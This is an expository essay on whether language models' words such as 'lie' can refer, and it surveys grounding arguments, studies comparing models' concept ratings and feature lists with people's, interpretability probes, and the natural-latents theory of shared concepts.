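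A representation must be capable of being wrong, so carrying information isn't enough. Some optical illusions make these cells fire when there is no edge, and the history condition explains why that is an error. Evolution preserved the cells because detecting edges was useful to animals, so detecting edges is their function, just as pumping blood is the heart's function. A cell that fires without an edge is failing at its function.

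Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model trained on text can meet the information condition through other people. Dogs affect what people see, what people see affects what they write, and what they write affects the model. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have said or written, but they are still about uranium. People also learn what "democracy" means through social practices rather than contact with an object.

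For the history condition, they rely mainly on the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Suppose judges choose the more accurate answer from each pair, and training makes such answers more probable. Training then strengthens internal states that carry information about the facts, because those states help the model produce the answers judges choose. Tracking the facts becomes the states' function, and they keep that function even when the model makes a mistake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also argues that the training of language models provides the required kind of selection.

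Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), objects that this further training is fairly marginal. Models were already impressive before it, so it would be odd if the training determined whether their words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, it seems rightly, that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states.

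Søgaard's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a model is already so good that the further training leaves its parameters unchanged. It now has the right history, but an identical copy that never had the training does not, so only the first refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. They imagine an untrained network whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly, and say that its states would represent nothing. Their position is consistent, but two such models would give the same answers about Ana and have the same activations, so no experiment on the models themselves could show which one's "lie" was grounded.

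*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges the claim that further training ties models to facts. Judges reward answers they believe are accurate. If they all wrongly believed that the museum opened on Mondays, training would favour the answer "open". The paper concludes that this training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. A defender could reply that judges are usually right about such matters, and that a mechanism can have the function of tracking facts even if an imperfect process shaped it. But the judges' choices do not favour the truth over a belief they all share. Automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, would avoid this problem where they are possible.

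### The argument from next-word prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that initial training on text can satisfy the history condition without any human judges. This conflicts with a common argument against models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) quotes one version, which holds that a basic language model knows nothing because all it ultimately does is predict sequences. The full argument is that a model's only task is to predict words, which requires knowing only which words follow which, so the model learns nothing else.

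The argument's weak point is its claim about what prediction requires. Søgaard gives the example of a line from a Shakespeare sonnet with its last word missing: "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". Someone who knows the poem will remember "viewest", but anyone else must work out what would make sense. Models have room to memorize only a small part of their training text, so they usually need another way to predict the missing word.

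Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why representing the world might be a good way to predict text. There are far more possible descriptions of situations than there are situations. A writer can convey in thousands of ways that Ana thinks the museum is closed, and each wording affects what is likely to come later in the story. A network could store all these wordings and their consequences separately, but it would be more efficient to infer the belief from the wording and predict the rest from the belief. The belief would then be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred because it explains what is observed. Training favours efficient solutions of this kind because predicting a text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well.

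Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Its training data included no pictures of the board and no statement of the rules. Researchers nevertheless found that its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When they altered the activations so that an opponent's piece became the player's own, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was using this information to predict moves.

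Othello-GPT shows that a system trained only to predict can learn about the situation behind the sequence, so "it only predicts words" fails as a general argument. But Othello, unlike most writing, has a small board and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect initial training to produce grounding only in limited areas. They also cite work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who found that the statistics of the training text strongly influence what models do. A model might track the board in Othello and still rely on wording to decide whether someone lied. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats it as a live hypothesis that models track truth, and says that if they don't, it probably won't be useful to say that they have beliefs. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) addresses the further question of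 whether a resemblance in structure could be enough to ground a representation, and also treats it as open to empirical investigation.

### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it. Someone who writes that snow is white has seen snow or relies on people who have. A model learns only that people write such sentences. Its output is often informative because the writers had already connected their words to the world, and because a reader interprets the result.

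They make this precise with sets. Let *h* be the situation of a person with a question, P_human(*h*) the set of claims she could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) the set of claims she would take from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*), meaning that every claim in its output is also in the human set. A claim in the output that falls outside the human set is a hallucination. For example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A true answer can also count as a hallucination, as when a customer-service chatbot correctly explains how to write a program but its sources cover only the company's services.

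Floridi and colleagues conclude that models cannot literally lie as humans do and can only hallucinate. Their formula doesn't establish this, because it compares claims with sources and leaves out what the speaker believes. It would treat Ana's lie and her honest mistake alike, because both make the same false claim. The conclusion depends on a separate premise, that a speaker must be accountable for what it asserts, and this premise bears on whether a model can be sincere.

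They do reply directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that even if some of a model's states track features of the world, the tracking depends on grounding that people have already done. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that the meaning came from people, but distinguish its origin from the question of whether the model's states have meaning. Similarly, Luke's message was about Peano even though he got the name "Peano" from other people.

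A better version of the objection is that people borrow many of their words, but not all of them. Someone who has only read about uranium has still handled metal and felt heat, so the descriptions she relies on eventually lead to things she has encountered. A text-trained model has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call its complete dependence on other people a substantial difference from the biological case. If the account based on chains of use is right, this difference doesn't prevent a model's words from referring, but it could still limit what the model understands.

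Floridi and colleagues set a very high standard for avoiding this dependence. They don't think a robot with cameras and hands would meet it, because the robot would process sensor data instead of experiencing the world. But a human brain also works on signals from sense organs. Unless they can explain what experience adds to such signals, it is hard to say what kind of machine would meet their standard.

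Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, rejects the idea that a word is either linked to an object or not. We can't inspect the link between another person's word "Paris" and the city, so we judge that she is talking about Paris because she distinguishes it from Paris, Texas, accepts corrections, and can carry on a conversation about it. Rhee calls the whole pattern a referential profile, which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social uses. A model has no childhood memory of Paris, but it may have other parts of the profile, learned from human writing and stored as numbers. Rhee therefore allows that models may refer in a derivative way, but doesn't claim that they refer as people do.

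This proposal usefully replaces a yes-or-no question with several that researchers can test. But it doesn't fit Luke well, because he can refer to Peano despite having hardly any profile for him. Profiles seem to explain understanding a word better than they explain using it to refer.

### "Lie" and "dog"

Most of these arguments use words for things that people can see and touch, but "lie" names a relation between what someone says and what she believes. If chains of use are enough for reference, a model can inherit the reference of "lie" from human speakers as easily as that of "dog". But the boundaries of what "lie" refers to may be less definite. Botanists can settle whether a tree is a beech, but no expert can settle whether a true statement that the speaker believed was false is a lie, when a substantial minority of English speakers say it isn't. Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that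 a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make it indeterminate what its words refer to. This matters for "lie" because some communities apply the word by a different standard, as Danziger found with Mopan Maya speakers.

The senses help much less with "lie" than with "dog". A film of Ana talking to Ben could look the same whether she was lying or mistaken, so Harnad's proposal to ground words in sensory features would explain little about what "lie" refers to, even for people. A model that has never seen anything is therefore at less of a disadvantage with "lie". But it may lack people's experience of holding beliefs, discovering that some were wrong, and saying things they knew were false. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside a model corresponds to this experience.

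Text also contains actual lies, but only descriptions of dogs. The octopus never encounters a coconut, but it does encounter a lie if one islander lies to the other about how many coconuts he has left. Training text includes fraudulent emails, fake reviews and false testimony. These lies can affect a model without anyone noticing and describing them, so the causal path from lies to the model can be shorter than the path from dogs. This makes the information condition easier to meet for "lie" than for "dog".

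But a written lie doesn't show what the writer believed. To learn about lying from Ana's message "The museum is open", a model needs evidence of her belief, such as an earlier message in which she told a friend that the museum was closed. Fiction can provide such evidence because a narrator can state what a character believes. With real lies, the evidence usually comes from a confession or an investigation, so a model can recognize mostly those that people exposed. It could easily learn to track false statements that someone later denounces, rather than lies. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this possibility in general terms when they suggest that the content of a model's states may be "alien", dividing up the world differently from human concepts.

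The history condition is also harder to meet. In Othello, the board determines which moves are legal, so a network that tracks the board will predict every move better. But a liar tries to write what an honest person would write, and if he does it well, knowing that he is lying barely helps to predict his next word. It helps more later, when Ben reaches the locked door and the story continues with either "she had lied" or "she had been mistaken". Initial training therefore rewards a model for distinguishing lies from mistakes, but less often than it rewards Othello-GPT for tracking the board. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this makes "lie" harder to ground than "dog", even though the training text contains many lies.

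Further training for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière list "honesty or factual accuracy" as a single standard that developers train models to meet, but a statement can be sincere and still inaccurate, as Ana's honest mistake was. When judges reward accurate answers about museums, they strengthen states in the model that track museums, but these rewards don't specifically train it to track what a speaker believes.

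Judges could instead compare a model's verdicts on stories that use nearly the same wording but differ in what the speaker believes. Rewarding correct verdicts would strengthen states in the model that track the speaker's belief, at least within the stories. The objection that training follows human opinion would also be weaker here, because the way competent speakers use "lie" helps determine what counts as a lie, whereas their opinions don't determine when a museum opens.

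## How closely models' abstract concepts match people's

Psychologists can compare two people's concepts without settling what their words refer to, and researchers now use the same methods on language models. Each study usually covers hundreds or thousands of words, many of them abstract words such as "justice" or "betrayal", which don't stand for anything people can see or touch. The results depend heavily on the method. Models rate words much as people do, but when asked to list what a word brings to mind, they give answers that differ greatly from people's.

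### Rating and listing

In a rating study, the researcher chooses the scales. In *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness*, Troche, Crutch and Reilly (2017) had 328 people rate about 750 English nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, including colour, movement, emotion, morality and social interaction. For the emotion scale, people rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I relate this word with human emotion".

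In *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) divided 296 abstract German nouns among 60 volunteers so that ten people saw each word. For each word, the volunteers wrote down about four properties, situations or associations that came to mind, and two coders sorted the answers into categories. For "sympathy", the answer "hug" counts as sensorimotor because it concerns the senses or bodily movement, "friends" counts as social, and "joy" counts as an internal state. "Sun" is a verbal association because it goes with sympathy without describing it. About a third of the answers were sensorimotor, another third were internal states, 26% were verbal associations and 8% were social.

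Ratings cover only what the researcher thought to ask about, and the scale itself prompts people to consider it. Lists show what people think of unprompted, but only if they can put it into words. Troche and colleagues consider listing better suited to concrete words, since the features of a drill are easier to list than those of magnitude.

### Measuring similarity

Suppose that a person and a model rate three words for emotion and morality, with these invented results:

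| Word | Person: emotion | Person: morality | Model: emotion | Model: morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Betrayal | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistake | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The simplest method is to compare the person and the model on one scale at a time. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here the person and the model rank the words in the same order for emotion and again for morality, so the correlation between their rankings is 1 on both scales.

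But they disagree about lying. The person's ratings put a lie close to a betrayal, while the model's put it close to a mistake. To detect this, researchers treat a word's ratings as coordinates and calculate the distance between each pair of words:

distance = √((difference in emotion)² + (difference in morality)²)

For the person, "lie" is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 from "betrayal" and √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 from "mistake", and "betrayal" is 6.4 from "mistake". The model's distances for the same pairs are 5.7, 1.4 and 7.1. From shortest to longest, the pairs rank 1, 2, 3 for the person and 2, 1, 3 for the model, so the rankings correlate at only 0.5. This method, called representational similarity analysis, compares only distances, so it also works when the person's distances come from ratings and the model's from its activations.

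Because people don't agree perfectly with one another, researchers estimate how closely one group of people would match another, and treat that figure as the ceiling for a model.

### Ratings

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture, did not directly concern the body. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions, such as how far people experience a flower through movements of the torso.

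The models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5 on most of the seven non-bodily scales, and less strongly on the sensory and action scales. Xu, Peng and colleagues also tested whether a model matched an individual person less well than another person would. They found no sign of this for GPT-4 on any non-bodily scale, on four of the six sensory scales, or on two of the five action scales. The other three models matched a person less well than another person would on every sensory and action scale. When the researchers compared distances between words, the two OpenAI models matched people slightly less well for the senses and much less well for actions, while Google's models did much worse on both.

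All four of those models are now very old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated Troche and colleagues' rating study with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people at 0.76 on average, against a ceiling of about 0.87. The strongest models reached 0.84 to 0.89 on the sensory scales but only 0.12 to 0.58 on the movement scale. Among Google's open Gemma models, the correlation on the sensory scales rose from about zero at 4 billion parameters to 0.70 at 27 billion. Much of the sensory weakness that Xu, Peng and colleagues found therefore seems to disappear in larger models, but the weakness on movement remains.

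Training on pictures is a less certain remedy. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text matched people better on scales related to vision, but those models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that image-trained models did no better than their text-only counterparts on a test of sensory contrasts. BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest, at 72%.

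For a concept like lying, the scales for emotion, morality, thought and social interaction matter more than those for colour or movement. On the more relevant groups of scales, the ratings of all 21 models in *The Grounding Gap* correlated with people's at between 0.58 and 0.84, and model size made little difference.

### What models list

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the models English versions of 293 of Harpaintner and colleagues' words, with the original instruction to list four things that came to mind. Each model produced ten lists per word, to match the ten human volunteers.

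| | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states and emotions | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Verbal associations | 26.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Correlation with people | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The correlations measure whether a model gives each type of answer for the same words as people do. A model could give as many sensorimotor answers as people overall and still score badly if it gave them for different words. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of about 0.38, and larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones.

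A second experiment used 235 other abstract words and different categories. The task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess each word. The best correlation was 0.37 for these words and 0.53 for 119 concrete words, against a ceiling of 0.92 for both. Chlapanis and colleagues regard the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but the large shortfall for concrete words suggests that the gap exists for both kinds and is wider for abstract ones.

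Differences in coding could account for part of the gap. In the first experiment, another model sorted the answers into categories, and the correlations barely changed when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand. But neither the researchers nor the model coded the original German answers, and the 2018 coders may have distinguished descriptions from associations differently. This is less of a concern in the second experiment, where the automatic coder agreed with the original human coding 69% of the time, while the two human coders had agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

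Chlapanis and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the mismatch. Asking three leading models for eight or twelve answers instead of four raised the highest correlation with people's answers to only 0.35. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word raised it to only 0.34. Telling the models to recall their own experiences of the thing in question made all three match people less well.

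The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make its concepts match people's less closely. The researchers could test two small models before and after that training, using the same prompt. The earlier versions correlated with people at 0.41 and 0.45, and the assistants at 0.37 and 0.36. The earlier versions also mentioned more internal states than the assistants, though they still gave far more verbal associations than people did. These figures are less reliable than the others because the prompt had to include three worked examples, which could have affected the answers.

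The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though different companies built them. Overlapping training text may be one reason. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation with people only to 0.39, so their differences from people didn't cancel out. If three models agree that Ana betrayed Ben, that may be weaker evidence than three people agreeing, because the models could all be making the same mistake.

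### Information the lists leave out

When asked, models can often supply what they leave out of their lists. For 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the 21 models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the missing information inside two Gemma models using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often recognize what a feature responds to. The team had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write sentences ending in nouns with strong sensory, emotional or social content. In one sentence, friends jump out of the dark on someone's birthday because they have planned a "surprise". The team then removed the nouns and noted which of the Gemma models' features were active just before each gap.

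They then recorded the activity of the same features just before the models listed properties of the words in the rating study. For most scales, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. The models therefore had information about emotion and social life available when they began their lists, even if little of it appeared in the answers.

In a steering test, the researchers held one feature at a high level while the smaller model wrote its lists. Raising an emotion feature increased the share of internal-state answers by 9.4 percentage points, and raising a social feature increased the share of social answers by 14.7 points. This shows that the features can influence what the model lists, but not how the model normally uses them. Some features also responded to more than their labels suggest. One that tracked ratings of movement seemed to respond to forceful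 or momentous events in general.

### Human-like structure from prediction alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about what models learn from text. They studied models trained only to predict text. They showed Llama 3 70B several descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". Given 24 examples, the model produced the right word 89% of the time. The researchers used the activations from which it produced the word as its representation of the concept.

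The distances between these representations correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The representations also placed objects in human categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy. They encoded rankings within a category too, such as which animals are fastest. Across 52 such rankings, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

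The match was weaker for judgments about appearance. When people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's distances predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a human ceiling of 68%. The predictions were least accurate when people relied on colour or texture.

This result conflicts with *The Grounding Gap* less than it seems to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues mostly studied objects, and they leave a fuller study of abstract concepts to later work. They also used a definition to draw out each concept, whereas a listing task captures only what the model happens to mention. They add that a model does not necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text. But models' lists for concrete words also differed considerably from people's, so the difference between objects and abstractions can't be the whole explanation, and the method seems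 to matter at least as much as the choice of words.

### What blind people know about colour

Researchers can test how much someone can learn about an experience from language by studying people who have been blind from birth. Many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. The philosopher John Locke had thought that they could not understand colour. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also share the common intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

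Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues that asked blind and sighted people about the colours of various objects. Sighted people agreed with one another more about an object's usual colour, but the two groups were equally good at judging whether two randomly chosen examples of an object would have the same colour. Both groups thought a match was more likely for two fire trucks than for two pairs of trousers. Some blind participants wrongly said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat, while most sighted participants explained that white fur hides a bear in the snow. The blind participants still understood how an animal's colour could help it survive.

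Blind people may also know an object's colour without using it to categorise the object. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour to sort the same foods into groups. This is similar to the gap between models' ratings and their lists, and it doesn't show that the blind participants failed to understand the word "banana".

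The comparison with blind people has limits, as Trott also warns. A blind person can touch, taste and hear, and has felt the heat of a fire that others describe as red. The studies therefore show that people can learn a great deal about a missing sense from language when they have the other senses, but not how much a system with no senses can learn that way.

Evidence from models themselves is more direct. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that language models' internal arrangement of colours most resembles human colour perception in the early and middle layers. The resemblance fades in the later layers, probably because they specialize in choosing the next word. As with the Gemma features, a model can contain human-like information that has little effect on what it writes.

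### Betrayal and inner states

*The Grounding Gap* reports results for whole sets of words, so it has no figures for "lie", "honesty", "trust" or "betrayal" individually. But Harpaintner and colleagues grouped their words by the kinds of answers people gave. For a group of 113 words that included "argument" and "criticism", 44% of the answers were internal states, and social answers were more than twice as common as for other words. For a smaller group that included "theory" and "dignity", half of the answers were verbal associations. "Betrayal" is probably more like "argument" than "theory", so it would be especially noticeable if a model listed too few internal states for it.

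A person thinking of betrayal might write "hurt", "anger", "best friend" and "crying", while a model might produce "treason", "disloyalty", "Judas" and "deception". The model's words are all relevant, but they leave out what it is like to be betrayed.

This omission need not lead to a wrong verdict in clear cases. If Ben tells Ana a secret and she sells it to a newspaper, she has betrayed him even if he never finds out and so never feels hurt, because he trusted her and she knowingly broke that trust. Feelings matter more in doubtful cases. If Ana told only her sister, we would want to know how much the secret meant to Ben and whether he would mind her sister knowing. A model that considers his feelings only when someone mentions them could misjudge the case, or give him bad advice about whether to forgive her.

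The inner states that matter for "lie" are the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Harpaintner and colleagues' category covers thought and motivation as well as emotion, and *The Grounding Gap* doesn't report them separately. Leaving out mainly emotions should have little effect on how models judge lies, but if they also leave out beliefs and intentions, they miss the main difference between a lie and an honest mistake.

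Listing different things for a concept doesn't necessarily mean understanding it differently. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns against reading such lists as a direct record of what people represent, partly because some aspects of meaning are hard to put into words. A lawyer and a teenager would probably list different things for "betrayal", but we wouldn't normally say that one of them didn't understand it.

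Asking models to rate words may make them look better than they are. A model asked to rate "betrayal" for emotion doesn't have to recognize on its own that emotion is relevant. Success on one kind of question also may not carry over to another. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and actions. On a separate set of words, the match between how the model and people arranged the words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training the model in a question-and-answer format instead improved its ratings much less.

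The lists are better evidence of what a model will consider without being prompted. This matters because someone who asks a chatbot whether Ana treated Ben fairly won't supply a scale for rating hurt feelings. An experimenter could test whether the lists also reflect the model's grasp of the concept by varying Ben's feelings as well as Ana's beliefs in matched versions of a story, then asking whether she betrayed him or lied to him. If the models that list the fewest inner states also misjudge the most stories, their lists reflect a gap in understanding, but if they judge the stories as well as people do, the lists probably reflect only a different way of answering.

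## What it would take for two minds to share a concept

A lawyer and a teenager who list different things for "betrayal" can still discuss a betrayal. Their concepts can differ, but must correspond closely enough for the word to guide both of them correctly. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how people could translate the concepts inside AI systems into their own, have tried to define this correspondence mathematically. In their account, called interoperable semantics, a word's meaning is the mental content it produces in a hearer, provided that it produces equivalent content in other hearers.

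### Clusters first, words second

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) starts from how quickly children learn words. A child who has heard "dog" a few times can usually apply it to new dogs. Suppose a child's view at one moment contains a million bits of information, and "dog" could mean any rule that divides such views into two groups. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules, and a child choosing among all of them would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore choose from a much smaller set of candidates.

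A commenter on the post objected that the set of possible meanings could still be enormous if speaker and hearer share expectations. For example, someone from Earth who hears that a friend is waiting on "the moon" knows which moon is meant, although the galaxy contains many. The reply accepted this and restated the claim to say that only a few meanings can seem likely to the learner. Either way, speaker and hearer must agree on most of what a word could mean before anyone says it.

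On this account, people first sort what they observe into clusters, without needing any words, and then attach a word to a cluster after hearing a few examples. A toddler who has seen plenty of cows already has the cluster, so an adult only has to point at one cow and name it.

To illustrate this, Wentworth and Lorell used a standard dataset of petal and sepal lengths and widths from about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, with each run representing one person. If both runs find the same clusters, one named flower from each cluster is enough to teach both people the words. But the runs could divide the flowers differently, and then the same word would mean different things to each person.

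### Natural latents

A cluster label is a latent variable, which means it explains the measurements but is not itself measured. Let Λ be the latent variable and X₁, …, Xₙ the observations, such as the four measurements of a flower. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ natural if it meets two conditions.

The mediation condition is that the observations are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

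For example, the early rolls of a loaded die help you predict later ones, but only until you know exactly how the die is loaded.

The redundancy condition is that you can still work out Λ when any one observation is missing:

H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here X₋ᵢ means all the observations except Xᵢ, and ε is a small number. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. After a thousand rolls of the die, ignoring one of them hardly changes your estimate of how it is loaded.

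*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter redundancy condition, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, which requires each observation Xᵢ to almost completely determine Λ by itself. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition because a thermometer anywhere in the container gives the same reading.

They then prove when one observer's variable can be computed from another's. Call the observers Carla and Dan. They must give the same probabilities to the observations, and each must have a variable that makes the observations independent. Carla can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Dan's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. When the conditions hold only approximately and there are two observations, the uncertainty about Carla's variable, given Dan's, has a limit:

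H(Λ_Carla | Λ_Dan) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In this formula, ε_med measures how far Dan's variable falls short of making the observations independent, and ε_red measures how far Carla's falls short of the stricter redundancy condition.

The proof works because Dan's variable makes the two observations independent, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Carla's variable, since she can work it out from either observation alone. Dan's variable is guaranteed to contain hers only if she can use either one. Suppose Dan uses the first observation as his variable, which trivially makes the two observations independent. Carla's variable is then a function of his only if the first observation is enough to reveal it. If Dan uses the second observation instead, that one must be enough to reveal it too.

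Suppose someone flips a bent coin in two batches of 1,000. Carla's variable is whether the first batch was mostly heads, and Dan's is how bent the coin is. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, which gives a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits. Once we know how bent the coin is, at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about Carla's variable.

The irises need a different limit, because they have four measurements and meet only the leave-one-out condition:

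H(Λ_Carla | Λ_Dan) ≤ Σᵢ [H(Λ_Carla | X₋ᵢ) − H(Λ_Carla | X)] + H(Λ_Carla | X) + H(Λ_Dan | X)

The sum adds up how much Carla's uncertainty increases when each measurement is left out. The other two terms are each observer's uncertainty with all the measurements available. For the two runs of the program, the limits were 0.37 and 0.44 bits, depending on which run's labels were computed from the other's. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions, compared with about 1.57 bits for someone who knew nothing about a flower, so the labels mostly matched.

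This example is easier than real life. The program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so its clusters meet the mediation condition automatically. The runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, which the calculation ignores. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out that exact natural latents almost never occur, so in practice the size of the errors matters most.

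### Was Ana lying?

Suppose that Carla and Dan have records of many afternoons on which the museum was closed and Ana told Ben it was open. On half of them she was lying, and on the other half she had misread the timetable. Carla could be a person and Dan a language model, as long as both have the same records. They have three clues, with these invented probabilities:

| Clue | If Ana is lying | If Ana is mistaken |
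|---|---|---|
| She tells Ben that the museum is open | 100% | 100% |
| She texts her sister that it is closed | 99% | 1% |
| She stays away from the museum herself | 99% | 1% |

We assume that the clues are independent once we know whether Ana is lying, which is the mediation condition. Before seeing any clues, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether she is lying. Seeing all three reduces this to 0.02 bits, mostly from the rare afternoons when the text and her behaviour conflict. Leaving out what she told Ben changes nothing, because she says the same thing whether or not she is lying. Leaving out either the text or her behaviour raises the uncertainty to 0.08 bits.

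Carla's variable is whether Ana is lying. Suppose Dan has a variable of his own that also makes the clues independent, and he can work it out from them as well as Carla can work out hers. The three increases in Carla's uncertainty are 0, 0.06 and 0.06 bits, and each observer has 0.02 bits of uncertainty remaining. Anyone who knew Dan's variable would therefore have at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about Carla's, and could guess it correctly at least 92% of the time. Dan might never have heard the word "lie", but a few labelled examples would be enough to teach it to him, because his variable would nearly match Carla's.

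If the clues are weaker, so that the text and Ana's behaviour each point the right way only 70% of the time, Dan can use "what Ana texted her sister" as his variable. This makes the clues independent, and his predictions about them are exactly as good as Carla's, but his variable matches hers on only 70% of afternoons, compared with 99% when the clues were strong. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same theory, gives a similar example. Two flips of a bent coin have no natural latent, even approximately, because two flips are too few to show how bent the coin is.

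The weak clues still overlap, since the text helps somewhat in predicting what Ana does next. But *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains that a measure of how much information two observations share doesn't establish that any one variable carries it.

The observers can also end up with concepts that translate in only one direction. Suppose half of Ana's lies are pranks. For these, she texts her sister an invitation to watch, then hides near the museum. The other lies are meant to keep Ben out of the house, so she texts her sister to ask for help with a surprise party, then goes home. Knowing that Ana is lying no longer makes the clues independent, because the text reveals which kind of lie it is and so where she will go. If Dan distinguishes pranks, parties and mistakes, we can work out Carla's variable from his, but not his from hers.

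A further problem arises when the observers' predictions differ. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one observer is almost certain that a cable delivers a million-bit message perfectly, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each allows a chance of about one in 2⁵⁰ that the other is right. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits, since one contains the entire message and the other is empty. A commenter replied that this is reasonable, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change a scientist's whole picture of the brain. That seems right, but it leaves a gap in the theory, because a person and a language model never make exactly the same predictions, and a small difference by this measure doesn't guarantee that their concepts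 match. The post does derive a guarantee for latents built in one particular way, but describes it as mediocre.

For lying, the most serious limitation is that small errors can hide the cases that distinguish one concept from another. Suppose one statement in a thousand is true even though the speaker believes it is false. Carla counts all of these as lies and Dan counts none of them, but they agree about everything else. The uncertainty about Carla's variable, given Dan's, is then at most 0.011 bits. By the theorem's standards they share a concept almost perfectly, although they disagree about every case like the prisoner's in Sartre's story. If a learner took falsity to be the essence of lying, measurements averaged over ordinary text would barely detect the difference.

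### Words for things that aren't teacups

Wentworth and Lorell built their account mainly for physical objects. They sketch how it might work for a teacup, which they treat as a rigid collection of particles. The cup's shape stays the same over time, so an observer can work it out at any moment. After the cup has moved for long enough, its shape is the only information about its earlier state that still matters. The shape is therefore roughly natural across time. The cup's path is natural across its particles, because they all move together. Nouns such as "teacup" would then name clusters of shapes, and verbs such as "fall" would name clusters of paths. They admit that the sketch proves nothing, leaves out adjectives and most other words, and doesn't specify which features of a shape or path an observer should use to form the clusters.

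Ana's afternoons suggest that the two conditions could apply to lying, even though a lie has no shape. Her text and her later behaviour happen at different times and places, and whether she is lying connects them. Generalizing from Ana to other people is harder, because the variable found in her afternoons is only one instance of lying. A witness who lies in court says and does different things, so an observer still needs some way to recognize that both people are lying. Wentworth and Lorell met this problem with "red", because finding the colour shared by the parts of one apple doesn't explain what the apple has in common with a red car. They have suggested two solutions but are unsure of the details of both.

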